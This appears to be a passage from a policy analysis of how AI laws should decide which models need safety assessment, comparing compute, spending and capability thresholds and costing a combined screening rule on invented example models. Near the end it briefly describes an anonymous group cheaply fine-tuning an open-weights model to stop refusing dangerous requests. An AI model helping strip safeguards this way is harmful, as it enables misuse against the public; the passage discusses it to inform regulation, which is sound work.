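Large developers change their models constantly, so once a drafter has chosen which companies to cover, someone still has to decide which of their models need a new assessment. Anthropic would require a new safety document when a publicly available model became materially more capable in a dangerous area or had materially weaker safeguards. It would also require a risk report on each covered company's models every six months. The ballot initiative would at first use numerical thresholds. One is a 50% increase in compute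 over the company's most capable earlier system, so a company whose best model took 2 × 10^25 operations would have to report a run of more than 3 × 10^25. A more capable model trained with the same compute would not meet this threshold.

The initiative also sets a threshold of a 20% improvement on any of four named benchmarks, which is meant to cover such a model. But a model that scores above 83% can't improve by 20%, because the result would exceed 100%. The commission would have to replace each benchmark before models reached that score.

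### Small developers and incumbents

A developer-based trigger can miss a dangerous model built by a small company. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need more legislation. This could happen soon, because the compute needed for a given ability is falling several-fold a year. The trigger is still a sensible way to find the most advanced models first, but the law needs another way to find dangerous models that it misses.

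Critics also object that such rules favour the companies that help write them. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that leading laboratories can afford many lawyers and will use regulation to keep others out. Le Pogam adds that Amodei's plan has no safeguard against the officials who would hold power over AI.

A high spending threshold weakens the first complaint, because a new competitor pays no compliance costs until it is large. Once it grows, though, it pays a larger share of its revenue than bigger companies do. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million and 0.1% for one that earns $10 billion. Increasing the duties in steps would help, as would giving companies a year to prepare after they cross the threshold.

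Large companies can also gain from how they draft a proposal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's June 2026 plan for federal regulation gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on threshold definitions, measurement methods or assessors. If Congress adopted such a plan as written, state rules could disappear before the federal ones worked. In its framework, Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal rules are at least as strong as its own proposals.

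### Capability triggers

A capability trigger, such as the federal cyber test, fits the risk better than compute or spending does, because it can find a dangerous model of any size. But nobody knows whether a model is above the threshold until someone tests it. If only developers of dangerous models have to test, a developer that hasn't tested can say it doesn't know whether the duty applies, and has a reason not to find out. Requiring a full test of every model would solve this but would put the same burden on a student's experiment as on a frontier model. A law therefore needs a rule that is easy to apply to decide who runs the first test.

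The ballot initiative's temporary threshold shows what a cheap test might look like. For up to 150 days after the commission opened, a system would qualify if it took more than 10^26 operations, passed at least three of five kinds of professional exam, such as those for lawyers and doctors, or worked alone on complex tasks for more than 48 hours. Developers could run the exams cheaply. The results would be a better guide to job losses, one of the initiative's main concerns, than to weapons, because a model can pass the bar exam even if it can't answer questions about virology.

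More specific thresholds already exist in the companies' own safety policies, but they are hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the outcome, namely whether the model would add expected harm on a severe scale. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on the model's abilities, such as whether it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold, although the company continued to test for cyber abilities. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. The companies also often use private tests, so outsiders can't check the results.

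The study proposes to translate the different wordings into one unit, expected harm. For each type of attack:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The harm that a model adds is the expected annual harm with the model minus the expected annual harm without it. Suppose criminals try a certain attack 10,000 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If a publicly available model raises the number of attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 1.5%, the expected harm rises to $360 million a year, so the model adds $160 million.

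The harm also depends on how a company releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by a factor that is 1 for public access through the developer's own service, lower for access limited to trusted customers, and possibly higher if anyone can download the weights. With a factor of 0.25 for trusted customers, the model in the example adds $40 million of harm a year. With a factor of 2 for open weights, it adds $320 million. A legal limit of $100 million would sensibly allow the first release but not the second, a distinction no compute threshold can make.

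The inputs are hard to estimate. If the model raises the success rate to 1.2% instead of 1.5%, the added harm falls from $160 million to $88 million, and public access becomes legal. A laboratory test can't detect a difference that small. An attack also has several steps, and its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If a model raises each of four steps from 80% to 90%, the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from 41% to 66%, so a test of any single step would understate the effect.

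Anterola and colleagues describe the inputs to their cyber model as illustrative. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number. For AI systems that do AI research, they would check whether progress had sped up beyond its earlier trend, which fits the wording of all three companies' policies.

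A common threshold is still worth having, because a company with strict rules is under pressure to relax them if its competitors' rules are weaker. For now, regulators can use a threshold to decide which models need closer study, but they would struggle to defend it in court as the only ground for blocking a release.

### A combined rule

A rule for training runs could include a screening step like the one planning law uses between its lower and upper thresholds. The numbers below are illustrative.

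Any developer planning a run of more than 10^24 operations would send the regulator a short notice before starting. On the chips in the earlier example, such a run costs about $1.4 million, so few hobbyists would have to file. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold would be 10^23, as in President Biden's order. The notice would list the planned compute, the type of data, any stronger model whose outputs the developer would use, the security arrangements and the release plans.

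Screening would have two short parts. Before training, an official would have ten working days to look for warning signs, such as data on viruses. After training, the developer would run a standard set of tests and send in the results before using the model internally. A developer could skip the tests if the official agreed that the model was too narrow to need them.

A full assessment would be mandatory for any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and from 10^25 FLOP if the developer meets Anthropic's revenue or spending test. Other models would need one only if screening indicated danger. The regulator would choose the assessor, and the assessment would take place before the developer used the model internally. Any developer that had to file a notice would also need an assessment before publishing the model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

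Finally, an independent body could designate a model for assessment even if the model falls below these thresholds. Its reasons might include outside test results, a serious incident or rapid growth in the number of users. The body would have to publish its reasons, and the developer could appeal.

Suppose developers file 300 notices a year at $5,000 each. Twelve models go straight to full assessment, and officials screen the other 288 at $50,000 each and send eight more to full assessment. If a full assessment costs $5 million, the yearly total is:

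300 × $5,000 + 288 × $50,000 + 20 × $5 million = $115.9 million

Full assessment of all 300 would cost $1.5 billion. A rule that covered only the ten models above 10^26 would cost $50 million, about $66 million less than the combined rule. By the error-cost reasoning used for construction projects, the combined rule is worth the extra money if it prevents one additional billion-dollar disaster every 15 years. Nobody knows the real costs, and delay could easily cost developers more than the fees.

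The number of assessors may matter more than the money. Wiblin writes that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every leading laboratory in depth, and Anthropic also acknowledges in its framework that independent evaluation is immature. Twenty assessments a year might be possible, but 300 would produce many superficial reports, as happened when South Korea lowered its threshold for disaster assessments.

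The quality of each report also depends on who judges it. Mowshowitz suspects that an unwilling company could easily game any required risk report, and notes that Anthropic wrote a separate safety framework for California's law alongside its own policy. The assessor therefore needs access to the model, and the regulator needs enforcement powers. Anthropic's framework suggests fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixes the problem, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. It would let lawmakers require the agency to seek these measures in court, which protects companies from arbitrary decisions but takes time.

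### Four models under the rule

The following models are invented, but each resembles a case that existing thresholds handle badly.

| Model | Compute | Rule at 10^26 alone | Anthropic's June 2026 test | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer's efficient model | 4 × 10^25 | Missed | Covered | Full assessment |
| University's weather model | 2 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Notice and screening |
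| Small company's model, trained on a stronger model's outputs | 4.6 × 10^24 | Missed | Missed | Screening, then full assessment if tests show danger |
| Open model that an anonymous group has modified | 10^21 added to 8 × 10^25 | Missed | Missed | Missed unless designated |

The efficient model is the easiest case. Its developer spends billions of dollars a year, so any model trained with more than 10^25 operations needs a full assessment. The training run would cost about $56 million on the chips in the earlier example, and the assessment would add about 9% to that. If the company's next model took only 8 × 10^24 operations, it would start with screening, but its test results should then trigger a full assessment.

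The university trains its model on weather records using a public supercomputer. The model can't write code or answer questions about chemistry, so an official can close the case after reading the notice. The university loses up to ten working days, and it and the regulator together spend about $55,000 on a needless case. A threshold of 10^25 without screening, like the European one, could cause the university far more trouble if the weather model counted as general-purpose. The same steps would lead to a different result if the university had trained on virus genomes. A biological model could be dangerous at 5 × 10^23, so the rule needs the lower figure for such data.

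The cost of an assessment is a bigger problem for the small company. Its training run and the outputs it learned from cost about $6.4 million, so a $5 million assessment would nearly double its spending. The assessor could reduce this by examining only the abilities that the screening tests flagged and reusing work from the assessment of the stronger model. The company might also hide where its data came from, especially if it broke the other developer's terms of use. The developer of the stronger model may notice the copying first. Anthropic's framework would create a channel for reporting it to the government, and a report could lead to designation.

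The notice threshold won't cover models like this for long. If the compute needed for the same ability falls sixfold a year, a model that takes 4.6 × 10^24 operations to train today will take less than 10^24 in about ten months. The regulator would then have to lower the threshold, which would bring in many more harmless models, or rely on designation.

The modified model is the hardest case. The group downloads a model that a large developer has published and trains it to stop refusing dangerous requests, which takes about 700 chip-hours and costs about $1,400. No workable compute threshold would catch this. A rule that also counted the original model's compute would require a notice from everyone who adapts an open model, including the hospital software firm in the earlier example, and the group would ignore the rule anyway.

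The only good time to assess a model with open weights is before the original developer publishes them. Testers can try to remove the safeguards and measure what the model does without them. The ballot initiative follows this approach by requiring a separate assessment for the decision to publish the weights, though it exempts a model once anyone may freely use and change it. The original developer bears the cost and may decide not to publish, in which case researchers and small companies would lose a model that most of them would have used harmlessly. If the original came from a country without such a rule, the regulator can designate the modified version and order companies under its jurisdiction to stop hosting it, but people who have already downloaded it will keep their copies.
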